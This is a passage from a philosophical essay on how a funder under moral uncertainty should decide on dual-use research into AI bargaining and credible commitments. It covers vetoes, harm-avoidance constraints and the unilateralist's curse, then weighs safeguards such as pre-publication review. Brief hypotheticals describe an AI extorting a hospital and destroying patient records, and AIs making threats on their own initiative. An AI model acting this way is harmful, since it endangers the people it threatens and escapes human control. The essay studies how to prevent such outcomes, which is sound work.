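| A lottery picks one view's favourite | Both grants | The lottery, with a 65% chance of the open grant |
| Each view gets its lowest score from the three options | Nothing | A lottery with a 30% chance of the open grant and a 70% chance of the restricted one |
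| Another funder pays for the open grant | The restricted grant | The open grant |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the disagreement point in the third row "anti-utopia". It might not be a possible outcome, because there might be no option that is the worst on every view.

Making no grant is probably the most realistic disagreement point for a funder, because a proposal that a committee can't agree on usually gets no money. But the money will then go to something else. Suppose that alternative would score 2 on all four views. The restricted grant scores only 1 for people alive now and 1 on the rights-based view, so the delegates for those two views would block it, even though it does no harm on any view. Whether a view vetoes a grant therefore depends on what else the funder could support, as well as on harm.

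The disagreement point matters even when money can be divided and nobody wants to block anything. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a donor with 60 per cent credence in a view that favours global health and 40 per cent in one that favours future generations. In one version, the health delegates are averse to risk and value a fraction *x* of the money at √*x*, while the future-focused delegates value their share in proportion to its size. If anti-utopia is the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives about 43 per cent of the money to health. If the disagreement point is a lottery, health gets about 50 per cent, because its delegates will accept less money to avoid the gamble. If each view's delegates spend their own share when talks fail, health gets 60 per cent.

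### When separate budgets cancel out

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) propose a "moral marketplace" in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. Each moral view's delegates start with a share of the budget proportional to credence in that view. They can spend it themselves or make deals with other delegates, but only when both sides gain. Without deals, this amounts to dividing the budget between worldviews.

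Their Procreation case shows how such a division can waste money. Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which implies that creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, the view that creating anyone is seriously wrong. Under the first view she should fund a fertility programme, and under the second a contraception programme. If she splits her savings equally between them, the births one programme causes offset those the other prevents.

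Malaria nets are also worthwhile on both views, though much less so than the programme each view favours. Let *f*, *c* and *m* be the fractions of her savings that Jane gives to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose that her donations are worth 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* on the utilitarian view and −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m* on the anti-natalist view. An even split between fertility and contraception is worth 0 on both views, while giving everything to nets is worth 3 on both. Each side would still rather fund its own programme whatever the other does, so they need a binding agreement to get the better result, and the Nash solution is to give everything to nets.

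This deal depends on the two sides having fairly similar amounts of money. Plant notes that a side with far more money may prefer to spend it on its own programme and tolerate some opposition. With the figures above, the utilitarian delegates would refuse to spend everything on nets if they had more than 65 per cent of the money. A partial deal could still work. If they had 80 per cent, having no deal would be worth 6 to them and −6 to the anti-natalists. Spending 56 per cent on fertility and 44 per cent on nets would be worth about 6.9 and −4.3, so both sides would do better than with no deal.

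Research on threats could produce the same kind of waste if one budget paid for the open grant and another had to pay for repairing the damage. Both sides might then do better by funding the restricted grant together.

Some choices allow no compromise between moral views. In the Trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless you push a man called George into its path, killing him. You have 10 per cent credence in a view that requires you to push him and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. You can only push him or not push him, and there are no concessions to trade between the two views.

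Kaczmarek and colleagues consider two ways to handle such cases. One is to hold a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of pushing George. The other is to take the option most likely to win that lottery, which is to leave him alone. They don't choose between the two. One author finds the lottery plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

The open and restricted grants are like this too, because once a method is public, nobody can withhold part of it again. A lottery would give the open grant a 65 per cent chance, and choosing the most likely option would make it certain. Neither rule gives the suffering-focused delegates a veto.

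### Trades and offsets

A funder can sometimes avoid deadlock by adding a better option. One such option is a trade, in which each side gives up a project that the other dislikes, as in the Procreation case. A compromise is harder to find when the two sides' favourite projects don't interfere with each other. Sides with equal budgets will then usually accept a compromise only if each thinks it does at least half as much good per dollar as its own favourite. Malaria nets were only three tenths as good in Jane's case, but they were acceptable because the alternative achieved nothing.

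An offset lets each side keep its favourite project and pay to reduce the harm that project does according to the other side's moral view. For example, programmes that make poor people richer may also increase meat consumption. Their funders could pay to promote plant-based food, and animal charities could avoid campaigns that would burden the poorest people.

When only one side's projects harm the other, its delegates have less reason to pay for an offset, because the other side has no harmful project to give up in return. For instance, AI projects may affect animals or the climate, but work on animals and the climate has little effect on AI. Similarly, the open grant does harm on the suffering-focused view, but a project to help victims of threats would probably do none on the total-welfare view.

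A veto can give the majority an incentive to compromise that it otherwise lacks. Suppose the funder combines the open grant with a programme that protects likely targets of threats, and the package scores 9 on the total-welfare view, 1.8 for people alive now, 1 on the suffering-focused view and 0.5 on the rights-based view. In an ordinary majority vote, the 65 delegates who prefer the open grant would reject the package, because the open grant alone scores 10 on the total-welfare view and 2 for people alive now. If a veto meant they needed the others' consent for anything beyond the restricted grant, they would gladly accept the package.

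Delegates who believe a lottery will decide the vote also have reason to prefer the package. The 65 delegates would expect only 8.25 and 1.65 from the lottery, and the other 35 would be much better off with the package. It could therefore win unanimously in Newberry and Ord's parliament, even though nobody has a veto.

In the moral marketplace, the opponents of the open grant might have to pay, whereas a veto makes its supporters pay for permission. If the total-welfare delegates could afford the open grant from their own share, they would need nobody's permission. The suffering-focused delegates could then offer them money to fund the restricted version instead, which would be worth 7 more to the suffering-focused side and 5 less to the total-welfare side.

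Delegates can also trade over time. Plant suggests that a side with strong objections to one decision might get its way by agreeing to concede a later one that it cares about less. He thinks the larger side would usually have reason to agree, since it may want the smaller side's help in future. But some delegates may refuse every offer because their view forbids an act absolutely.

### The case for vetoes

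Without a veto, a majority can repeatedly approve grants that are seriously harmful according to a minority view. Suppose the funder considers ten grants with the same scores as the open grant. A simple vote approves all ten, for a total of −40 on the suffering-focused view, even though the funder has 20 per cent credence in that view. Newberry and Ord's imaginary lottery gives the minority something to bargain with, but it helps only when someone can find a compromise.

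Vetoes also stop delegates from winning approval by claiming enormous benefits. An extreme view can dominate a weighted average, but under bargaining its delegate cannot force through a grant that the others reject. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that Nash bargaining resists fanaticism somewhat better than maximizing expected choiceworthiness does, but is not immune. Someone may still have to follow a view in which they have a tiny credence if a breakdown in talks would be disastrous according to their main view but hardly matter according to the unlikely one.

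There is also a practical reason to make it easier to block publication than to approve it. A funder can publish a withheld method later, but it can't take back a method that threateners have already copied. However, delay can also do lasting damage if AI systems make rash commitments before anyone offers them a safer way to bargain.

### The case against vetoes

Vetoes can easily stop a funder from making grants. If each view on its list has an independent 10 per cent chance of counting a typical grant as harmful, about 66 per cent of grants escape a veto with four views, 35 per cent with ten, and 12 per cent with twenty. Views are not really independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but adding views to the list can't reduce the number of vetoes.

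Like maximin, a strict veto gives an implausible view as much power as a plausible one. It prevents fanatical views from forcing a grant through, but makes it very easy for them to block one.

Requiring a minimum credence of, say, 10 per cent for a veto would help, but the outcome would then depend even more on how the funder counts views. Someone could remove the suffering-focused veto by splitting that view into three versions with less than 7 per cent each. Nash bargaining avoids part of this problem, because identical copies that divide a view's credence between them have the same combined influence as the original. But if the copies differ even slightly, each adds a new veto over anything below its own disagreement point.

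Merging views can also remove vetoes. If the funder merged the total-welfare and suffering-focused views and averaged their scores, weighted by credence, the open grant would score about 5.3 on the merged view. Only the rights-based delegates would then block it.

People with real vetoes may also hold out for concessions. Suppose a suffering-focused adviser privately scores the restricted grant at 3 but announces a score of −1. The funder may then add a protection programme to win consent it would have had anyway. Newberry and Ord suggest stipulating that imaginary delegates don't misrepresent their preferences, but a funder can't stipulate this about real advisers.

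Considering several decisions together can reduce deadlock. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. On the utilitarian view, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, but giving to reduce extinction risk is much better than giving to the homeless. On the common-sense view, killing is much worse, and giving to the homeless is slightly better. If she bargains over each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each, and the result is worth an average of 0 on each view. If she considers both choices together, she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which is worth 9 on each view.

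Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see it as a weakness that the result depends on how people group their decisions. This is partly why they tentatively prefer expected choiceworthiness. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that people should group all the decisions they can make together at the time. That works reasonably well for a funder, which can consider every proposal in a grant round at one meeting. Delegates could then give way on grants they mildly dislike in return for changes to those they think dangerous. But a delegate who can block the whole round could also demand more in return for consent.

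These problems seem serious enough to justify rejecting a strict veto. A funder could instead require a search for alternatives whenever a grant does significant harm on a view it finds plausible. If the funder finds an option that does no harm on any such view and has only slightly lower expected choiceworthiness, it should choose that option. The restricted grant meets this test, with an average of 3.0 compared with the open grant's 3.25. If the funder finds no such option, the objection would lower the grant's score but would not automatically block the grant. The funder would still have to judge how much expected choiceworthiness to give up to avoid harm on a minority view.

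### Agreements between real people

People with opposed moral views have tried to cooperate in this way. In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation, which focused on reducing suffering, drew up guidelines with several organisations that mainly wanted to protect humanity's long-term future. The guidelines covered how to write about the future. The foundation also planned research on cooperation and conflict involving advanced AI, which the Center on Long-Term Risk has continued.

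*EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) gives the foundation's side. Vollmer and colleagues feared that some readers might conclude from the foundation's work that the future would be bad and try to cause human extinction. They asked writers to discuss practical ways to reduce suffering instead of arguing that the future would be bad overall, to include strong arguments against their own views, and to take care with vivid descriptions of suffering. In return, they hoped for joint research retreats, advice from senior researchers and better access to large donors.

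*Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019) sets out what the other side would do. Under these guidelines, writers should acknowledge that humanity might survive and still have a future with a great deal of suffering, say when their arguments assume that creating happy people is very valuable, and, where appropriate, discuss ways to reduce astronomical harms. Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours, Bostrom, Ord and others endorsed the guidelines.

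This looks like a trade in which each side made small changes that mattered a lot to the other. Neither side gained a veto, since under both documents, writers were supposed to put honesty or truth before cooperation when the two conflicted. The Effective Altruism Foundation said in an online discussion of its 2020 plans that it would review the arrangement at the end of the year and might drop it. A commenter there noted that the two sides had made different kinds of concession: the foundation's writers had to present arguments against their own views, while the other side's had to discuss practical concerns it might not otherwise have had.

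Knutsson, who had worked at the foundation's research institute, criticised the guidelines as part of an effort to suppress ideas and debate. He linked them to a $1,000,000 grant to the foundation from Open Philanthropy, where Beckstead worked. He asked the foundation whether anyone at Open Philanthropy had suggested that the grant depended on the guidelines. A staff member replied that he couldn't share further information, so it remains unclear whether anyone had.

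Even without such a condition, the two sides had unequal bargaining positions. Vollmer and colleagues worried that mistrust could exclude their community from important networks and make it harder to attract large donors. In a bargaining model, they would have done poorly without an agreement, so they had reason to accept terms that a richer group might have refused. Discouraging some arguments may also have left readers with a less accurate picture of the debate, though both documents tried to guard against this.

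Vollmer and colleagues made one suggestion that closely resembles the restricted grant. They advised writers to share sensitive material privately with other researchers instead of posting it online, and said the foundation had already successfully raised awareness of risks of extreme suffering this way. Private sharing is much easier to agree on than a ban, because the author can still get comments and influence other researchers' work.

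## Do duties not to cause harm forbid funding risky research?

The illustrative grant's score of −3 on the rights-based view would be misleading if paying for the research broke a moral rule. A harm-avoidance constraint is a moral rule against causing harm, and larger benefits do not automatically justify breaking it. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) uses an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot. You are driving to a beach to save five people from the tide, and the only route that gets you there in time is a narrow path with somebody on it. Most people think it would be wrong to run her over, even though the five will otherwise drown.

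Part of the explanation is that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it. But driving on would also save five people, so reasons against doing harm must also be stronger than reasons to benefit people. A rule against harming need not be absolute. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* defends a version that forbids killing one person to save three but permits killing one to save billions. A funder who accepts such a rule can't defend a grant just by showing that it would prevent slightly more harm than it caused.

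Suppose the funder makes the open grant, and the group publishes a way for AI systems to prove their commitments. A criminal gang's AI uses the method to convince a hospital that it will destroy the patients' records unless the hospital pays. The hospital refuses, the AI destroys the records, and patients die. The funder could offer several excuses.

### "We only allowed it"

The distinction between doing and allowing harm differs from the one between acting and failing to act. For example, Foot pointed out that an actor spoils a play by not turning up. In her account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes, people do harm when they start a harmful sequence of events or keep it going. They allow harm when they fail to stop the sequence or when they remove something that would have stopped it.

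A funder that refused to pay for protecting the hospital would only have allowed the harm. Paying for the method is different because the money helped produce the tool the gang used. The funder might say that it only removed an obstacle, the gang's ignorance. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland classify removing obstacles as enabling harm, which they distinguish from both doing and allowing it. They argue that people should sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and still more to avoid doing it. The grant seems to fall near this middle category, so the funder's argument only partly excuses it.

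"Another group would have published the method anyway" is a weak excuse for a funder. In an example by Frances Howard-Snyder, a Gestapo officer called Franz tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same, but Franz is still a killer. Similarly, rival research reduces the difference a grant makes to the outcome, but the funder still took part in any harm that results.

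The funder may also have duties after publication. Jason Hanna imagines someone who poisoned a teapot in the morning and can still give a warning before someone drinks from it that afternoon. If she has to choose between giving the warning and saving five strangers from drowning, it seems she must give the warning. A funder that discovers a danger in work it paid for may likewise have a stronger duty to fund defences against that danger than against others.

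### "We didn't mean it"

Under the doctrine of double effect, people may sometimes cause harm that they foresee but don't intend. *The principle of double effect in ethics* lists the usual conditions. The act must not be wrong in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, and the harm must not be the means to that effect. The good must also be important enough to justify the harm, and it must not be achievable in a less troubling way. Several writers assume that the doctrine covers research that could be misused, though Uniacke, in *The Doctrine of Double Effect and the Ethics of Dual Use*, asks whether it is relevant at all.

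The funder easily meets the conditions about intention. It doesn't want anyone to threaten a hospital, and safer bargaining would be just as valuable if nobody did. A funder that hoped an early attack would frighten governments into action would not meet them, because it would be using the harm as a means.

The last condition is harder to meet because the funder could have made the restricted grant instead. If that would have done the same good with less danger, the open grant was wrong. But on the total-welfare view the restricted grant scores only 5 and the open grant scores 10, so the funder can say that the safer version would have achieved less. It then has to show that the extra good was worth the extra danger. The funder's good intentions protect it from the worst accusation, but they don't justify the grant.

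### "Somebody else made the threat"

Some philosophers doubt that a person does harm when the harm comes about through someone else's voluntary act. Warren Quinn suggested exempting harms that are remote from what we do and result more directly from someone else's wrongdoing. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the case of an arms trader who can sell weapons to a brutal dictator, knowing that the dictator will use them to murder civilians and can buy the same weapons elsewhere. The trader should refuse, which is hard to explain if only the dictator does harm.

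But the trader knows what his customer will do, and the funder does not. The funder is more like the publisher of a book about locks that most readers buy to protect their homes. We wouldn't usually blame the publisher for a burglary, but we might if the book contained instructions useful mainly to burglars. So the gang's free choice is a good excuse if misuse was unlikely and hard to foresee, but that excuse is weak if the funder paid for finished software for making threats credible.

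The excuse is also weaker if an AI makes the threat on its own initiative, because there may then be no responsible person between the funder and the victim. Quinn thought that a machine can act on someone's behalf. If a passenger could stop a train but lets it run somebody over because he wants to reach his destination, Quinn says the passenger kills that person. A company that lets its AI make threats because they are profitable seems to be in a similar position. The funder is less responsible than the company because the funder has no control over the AI. Fiona Woollard argues that whether people who design and use machines do harm or merely allow it depends partly on norms that society has yet to establish.

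### If no risk is acceptable

A rule against taking any chance of causing harm would make all of these excuses irrelevant, but it would also forbid nearly everything. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out, even driving a friend to the airport risks killing a pedestrian.

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that ordinary constraints lead to a similar result. If you drive to the supermarket, you delay other people slightly and may change which children they conceive, as in Greaves's example of helping the old lady across the road. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that once an action has altered the timing of 700,000 days of people's lives, it has probably changed a conception. The new person will affect many others, and over the centuries your trip will lead to fatal accidents that would not otherwise have happened, and will probably prevent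 about as many.

These effects might cancel out for someone who only adds up consequences, but not for someone who gives more weight to causing harm than to providing an equal benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that your trip will cause 1,000 deaths and prevent 1,000. Each death you cause counts as −3, each death you merely allow counts as −1, and each life saved counts as +1, whether you save it or let it be saved. The trip is then worth −2,000. If you stay at home, you have no reason to expect fewer deaths or more rescues, but you will only have allowed them, so they add up to 0. Buying milk can't make up the difference, so on this view you should stay at home and do as little as possible.

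This is the Paralysis Argument. MacAskill and Mogensen think its conclusion is absurd and treat that as a reason to doubt the usual constraints against causing harm. The argument isn't specific to risky research, since a committee that drives to a meeting to reject a grant also changes who is born.

One reply, from James Lenman, is that people can normally ignore effects they couldn't have foreseen. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that it is hard to say what counts as foreseeable. If an effect is foreseeable only when its probability reaches some threshold, then a button with a probability just below that threshold of killing a million people would be no more worrying than one with the same probability of killing one person.

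Another reply is that keeping still can also do harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you stay there until she suffocates, you have harmed her, not merely allowed her to die. MacAskill and Mogensen concede that they aren't completely sure their argument requires people to sit still, but they think cases where keeping still does harm are unusual.

Unruh (2023) gives a reply that is more useful to a funder in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*. She proposes that when an action doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm, judged in advance, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The trip to the supermarket will harm some people, but nobody can identify in advance a person it is more likely to harm than to benefit. Publishing a way to make threats believable, however, could foreseeably increase the risk to hospitals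 and other likely targets of extortion.

MacAskill and Mogensen criticise a related idea, that constraints lose their force when an action is good for everyone in expectation. They describe an ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save more patients on board. Everyone in town might be safer with this ambulance, but it still seems wrong to buy it. This case is also a problem for Unruh if she counts only a person's overall risk.

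MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to allow actions that aim to improve the very long-term future, because their expected benefits may be large enough to compete with the unforeseeable harms. That could permit research meant to prevent catastrophic wars between AIs. But people would then have to aim almost everything they do at improving the far future. The solution would also help only a funder with good reason to expect the research to make the future better, and sign uncertainty calls that expectation into question.

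### Ten small risks

A funder could instead set a limit and accept any risk below it. Suppose it refuses any grant with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm. Ten independent grants with a 0.5 per cent chance each would all pass, but the chance that at least one of them causes serious harm is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 4.9 per cent. If one applicant requested a single grant for all ten projects, the funder would have to refuse it, even though the projects and their risks are the same.

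Jackson and Smith (2006) raised this problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. They imagine two skiers who are each about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people. You may shoot a skier who intends to kill, but not one who is unaware of the danger, and you can't be sure which kind either skier is. Suppose you may shoot only if the chance of killing an innocent skier is below some limit. The chance that a particular skier is innocent might be just below that limit, while the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above it. You may then shoot either skier, but apparently not both. If you judge each shot separately to avoid this result, you may kill both skiers with two bullets, but not with a single bullet that hits both.

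Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch suggest applying the limit to each person's risk rather than the total. This works if the ten grants endanger different people, since nobody then faces more than a 0.5 per cent risk. But research on threats may repeatedly endanger the same likely targets, and someone exposed to all ten grants would face a 4.9 per cent risk. Under this rule, a funder could also expose 1,000 people to independent risks of 0.5 per cent each, which would harm five of them on average, but could not expose one person to a risk of 2 per cent.

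The 4.9 per cent figure depends on the grants' risks being independent. The total risk would be 0.5 per cent if all ten grants would do harm in exactly the same circumstances, and 5 per cent if no two could do harm together. So a funder has to estimate how the risks are connected as well as how large each one is.

A funder can avoid setting a sharp limit by giving a possible violation a large negative value. In one version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, saving lives is never worth more than 100, however many people are saved, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. No benefit can then justify a certain killing, but a large enough benefit can justify up to a 10 per cent risk of one. If the serious harm from a grant counts as −1,000, the expected harm is −5 for each of the ten grants and −50 for all ten, whether the funder considers them separately or as a package.

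The cap on benefits is needed because of a difficulty Barrington (2022) describes in *Deontological decision theory*: if some benefit can outweigh a small risk, a larger benefit should be able to outweigh a larger risk. But the cap also has strange effects. For example, if a project already saves enough people to be worth 99, saving a billion more can add only 1.

### Does it matter who bears the risk?

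A grant may protect some of the people it endangers. Suppose a hospital has a 2 per cent chance of being harmed in a conflict between AIs, and the grant cuts this to 1 per cent but adds a 0.5 per cent chance of harm from extortion. The hospital is safer overall, so it has reason to welcome the grant.

Some people with strict views about killing would still object. In a case from *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, people are inside suitcases and nobody knows who is where. Pushing whoever is on a bridge off it would cut each person's chance of dying from two thirds to one third. They would all vote for the push, but it means killing someone, and deontologists disagree about whether it is permissible. Appealing to what people would vote for is more convincing for a grant, which doesn't involve pushing anyone, but it works only if the people at risk are also the ones who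 gain. If the research prevents wars between powerful states' AIs but leads to more extortion of small hospitals, the hospitals may have good reason to vote against it.

Nobody can ask everyone who might be affected for consent. Sven Ove Hansson proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Road traffic may pass this test, because most people endangered by cars also benefit from the roads. A grant would have a better chance of passing if the researchers gave likely targets a working defence before publishing anything that threateners could use.

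A further problem is whether funding research can harm people who don't yet exist. On one account, an action harms someone only if she would otherwise have been better off, so it can't harm people who would never have existed without it. MacAskill and Mogensen note that many philosophers reject this account. It would also be a weak excuse for funding risky research, because many future victims of threats would have been born whatever the funder did. The account seems least plausible when an AI creates digital minds in order to torture them. It is hard to believe that the torture is harmless just because those minds would not have existed without the threat.

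### Better safe than sorry

Under the precautionary principle, people should guard against possible harm without waiting for proof. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, it is partly a response to past failures of regulation. Officials often disregarded dangers, such as lung disease from asbestos, until scientists had proved them, and by then it was too late to prevent much of the damage. Philosophers disagree about exactly what the principle requires.

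The standard objection to the principle is that doing nothing carries risks too. If the principle forbids anything that might lead to a catastrophe, it forbids funding the research, which might help threateners. It also forbids refusing to fund it, because AI systems might then fight a war that the research would have prevented. Since the principle rules out both options, it can't help funders choose between them.

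Someone who accepts a harm-avoidance constraint can reply to this objection that refusing would only allow a war, while funding might help to cause harm. But if, for example, harm the grant causes counts three times as much as harm it prevents, the constraint still permits the grant when the funder expects it to prevent more than three times as much harm as it causes. A weaker version of the principle says only that a lack of proof is no reason to ignore a serious danger. It avoids the objection more easily, because a funder can accept it and take the dangers of refusal just as seriously.

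### If the funder isn't sure

A funder may be unsure whether any such constraint exists, or whether paying for research can violate one. It could count a possible violation against a grant. Suppose, for illustration, that the open grant has a 5 per cent chance of leading to serious harm and the restricted grant a 0.5 per cent chance. Let *K* be how bad it would be, on the rights-based view, for the funder to have contributed to that harm, and suppose that nothing else matters on that view. If the funder's credence in that view is 15 per cent, as before, and the other views' scores are unchanged, the open grant is worth 3.7 − 0.0075*K* and the restricted grant 2.85 − 0.00075*K*.

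The earlier score of −3 for the open grant corresponds to a *K* of 60. The restricted grant is better than the open grant when *K* is above about 126, and making no grant is best only when *K* is above 3,800. So a funder can give the constraint a lot of weight and still have reason to make the restricted grant. But someone who believes the constraint is absolute will deny that *K* has any particular value.

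With a filter, the funder first rejects every option that breaks the constraint and then chooses the best of the rest, so it doesn't need a value for *K*. With a limit of 1 per cent, it would reject the open grant and make the restricted one. But it would have to defend that limit and decide how to add up risks across grants. A filter also gives a view with 15 per cent credence complete control over which options get through, much as a veto does. In the seventeenth century, Catholic theologians called Jansenists went further and held that people should avoid anything with even a small probability of being wrong, a rule that would again lead a funder to refuse almost everything.

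The funder could also respond to its doubts by looking for a safer version of the project. It can do this without a precise credence or a value for *K*, and doing so fits the doctrine of double effect, which requires that there be no less troubling way to do the same good. In the illustrative case, reducing the risk of serious harm from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent seems worth the small loss of expected choiceworthiness, if the publication review works.

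When a project has no safer version worth funding, weighing the constraint against the project's benefits is usually better than using it as a filter, because the funder can take account of how likely the harm is and how confident it is in the constraint. A filter makes more sense when the project's main product would be a ready-made tool for making threats. Misuse would be easy to foresee, and the funder would lose little by rejecting the project before calculating its benefits.

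## Who should decide, and what safeguards should a grant carry?

A funder that turns down a dangerous project stops it only if nobody else pays for it. Suppose five funders consider the same harmful project, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, so the project has about a 67 per cent chance of going ahead. This can happen even if every funder is careful and unselfish, because the project goes ahead if the most optimistic funder approves it.

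*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem, which can arise whenever each member of a group can act without the others' agreement. In one of its examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think it too dangerous to publish, but one mentions the discovery at a conference and the details soon get out. In a real case, a wealthy landowner named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia in 1859, and they became the country's most hated pest. Many other people could have brought them, but it took only one who thought a few rabbits "could do little harm".

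The curse is weaker when funders tend to make the same mistakes. If all five relied on one adviser, the chance of a wrong approval would stay at 20 per cent. Funders of research on threats probably overlap a good deal. For example, Jesse Clifton, who has co-written work on safe Pareto improvements, is a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation and a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, which committed $15 million to the Foundation. Such overlap is normal in a small field. It reduces the chance that one funder will mistakenly approve a project that the others would reject, but it also makes it harder for funders to notice a mistake they all share.

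### Lifting the curse

The simplest remedy is for funders to share their evidence and reasoning before any of them acts. They may still disagree, and when the information itself is dangerous, sharing it can be what they are trying to avoid.

A funder that can't consult the others can demand stronger evidence instead. Bostrom and colleagues model projects whose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and funders who estimate those values with errors that have the same standard deviation. In this model, each funder should approve only projects it scores above 0.54 if there are two funders, or above 1 if there are four.

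*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, examines how well people could do without talking to each other. In its example, 15 people each judge whether a paper would do good, and each is right 75 per cent of the time. One person's choice matters only if the other 14 don't publish, which suggests that they think the paper is harmful. But if everybody keeps quiet for that reason, silence stops being evidence. If good and bad papers are equally common, the solution is for each person who thinks the paper would do good to publish it with a probability of about 15 per cent. A harmful paper then comes out about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if everyone follows their first impression. A majority vote would approve it less than 2 per cent of the time.

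Voting works well for the five funders too. If a project needs three approvals, the chance that they wrongly approve it falls from 67 per cent to about 6 per cent. Giving each funder a veto would cut that chance almost to zero but block many good projects. If each funder has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, at least one will do so 67 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example of this reversed curse.

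Voting can also stop good work that most people underrate. Suppose a project is valuable but odd, so each of five funders has only a 30 per cent chance of seeing its merits. The project has an 83 per cent chance of being funded if any one of them can fund it alone, but only a 16 per cent chance if three must approve it.

Bostrom and colleagues accept that many advances began with people who defied their peers. One example they give is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They suggest that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that strong pressure to conform may have offset the curse in the past. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, uses their concession about rebels against them.

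Funders also have to decide who votes. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who thought an action was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to take it, so a vote among those who can act would lean towards acting. Funders that consider research on threats too dangerous probably don't have a programme for it, so a poll of funders with programmes would miss them. It would also miss hospitals and other likely targets of extortion.

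A funder can avoid much of the downside by requiring different levels of agreement for funding research and for releasing its results. Funding research is usually easier to reverse than releasing its results, so one enthusiastic funder could be enough to start most projects, while releasing a method that threateners could use would need wider agreement.

### Six safeguards and their costs

**Review before publication** reduces the risk that a paper helps someone make threats. Reviewers might ask the authors to delay a paper, or to publish its conclusions without the method. This takes time, and other researchers can't check or build on withheld work. Review also fails if one team member ignores the decision, as in the HIV example, so everyone involved should agree to it before the work starts. AI researchers often post papers online without waiting for a journal, so it makes sense to put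 this condition in the grant agreement.

**Private benchmarks** mainly limit capability spillovers, because developers can't train on questions they don't have. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to keep its benchmark of research skills in-house by default. But outsiders then have to trust the results. Coefficient Giving argues that governments and regulators need reliable measurements of what AI can do. A score nobody else can reproduce is of limited use to them. A funder could pay an independent tester to rerun a private benchmark. Even then, testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to the company's servers, so the funder should ask how the company will handle them.

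**Sharing with selected groups** lets people who build defences use a result before it becomes public. Guest and colleagues suggest giving some dual-use findings only to people working on safeguards. In 2023 they named the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as possible go-betweens. They warn that this conflicts with scientific norms of openness and will often be inappropriate. Selective sharing can also give a few large developers an advantage over everyone they bargain with. The protection weakens as the list grows. If 20 recipients each have an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking a method, the chance of at least one leak is about 33 per cent.

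**Narrow tests of clear failures** address the danger of changing how AIs bargain. DiGiovanni looks for mistakes that people can recognise without agreeing on how an AI should negotiate. For example, a model might misapply a definition it has just read, or claim that experts have settled a question they still dispute. Correcting such mistakes should have fewer unintended effects than making a model generally more conciliatory. But the tests may miss most of what matters. DiGiovanni expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he is unsure how much we can learn about later models from today's.

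**Staged funding** can limit any of these harms if the warning signs appear early enough. Suppose a project has a 60 per cent chance of doing 4 units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 8 units of harm. Its expected value is −0.8, so the funder should refuse to fund it all at once. But suppose a harmless first stage can show whether the project is good or harmful with 75 per cent accuracy, and the funder continues only if the result is encouraging. The expected value is then 0.6 × 0.75 × 4 − 0.4 × 0.25 × 8, or +1.

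Schmidt Sciences, one of the backers of the 2026 call for multi-agent safety research, already pays for large projects through a series of one-year awards. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, it renews them mainly on scientific progress, so a funder worried about harm would have to add the risk of harm to the annual review. Yearly funding makes hiring harder, because some universities need several years' money before they can advertise a postdoctoral job. Schmidt Sciences makes exceptions for them.

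**Outside critics from opposed worldviews** can notice harms that a project's supporters overlook or don't count as harms. Guest and colleagues recommend consulting external experts and having people deliberately look for flaws in a proposal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's structure could help with this. It has several evaluation tracks, including a Fairness Track with three recommenders, and according to the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, recommenders from every track in the main round can evaluate all eligible applications. Criticism slows decisions, and each critic who reads a sensitive proposal might leak it. A funder should answer serious objections in writing but doesn't have to give critics a veto.

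### What funders ask about harm

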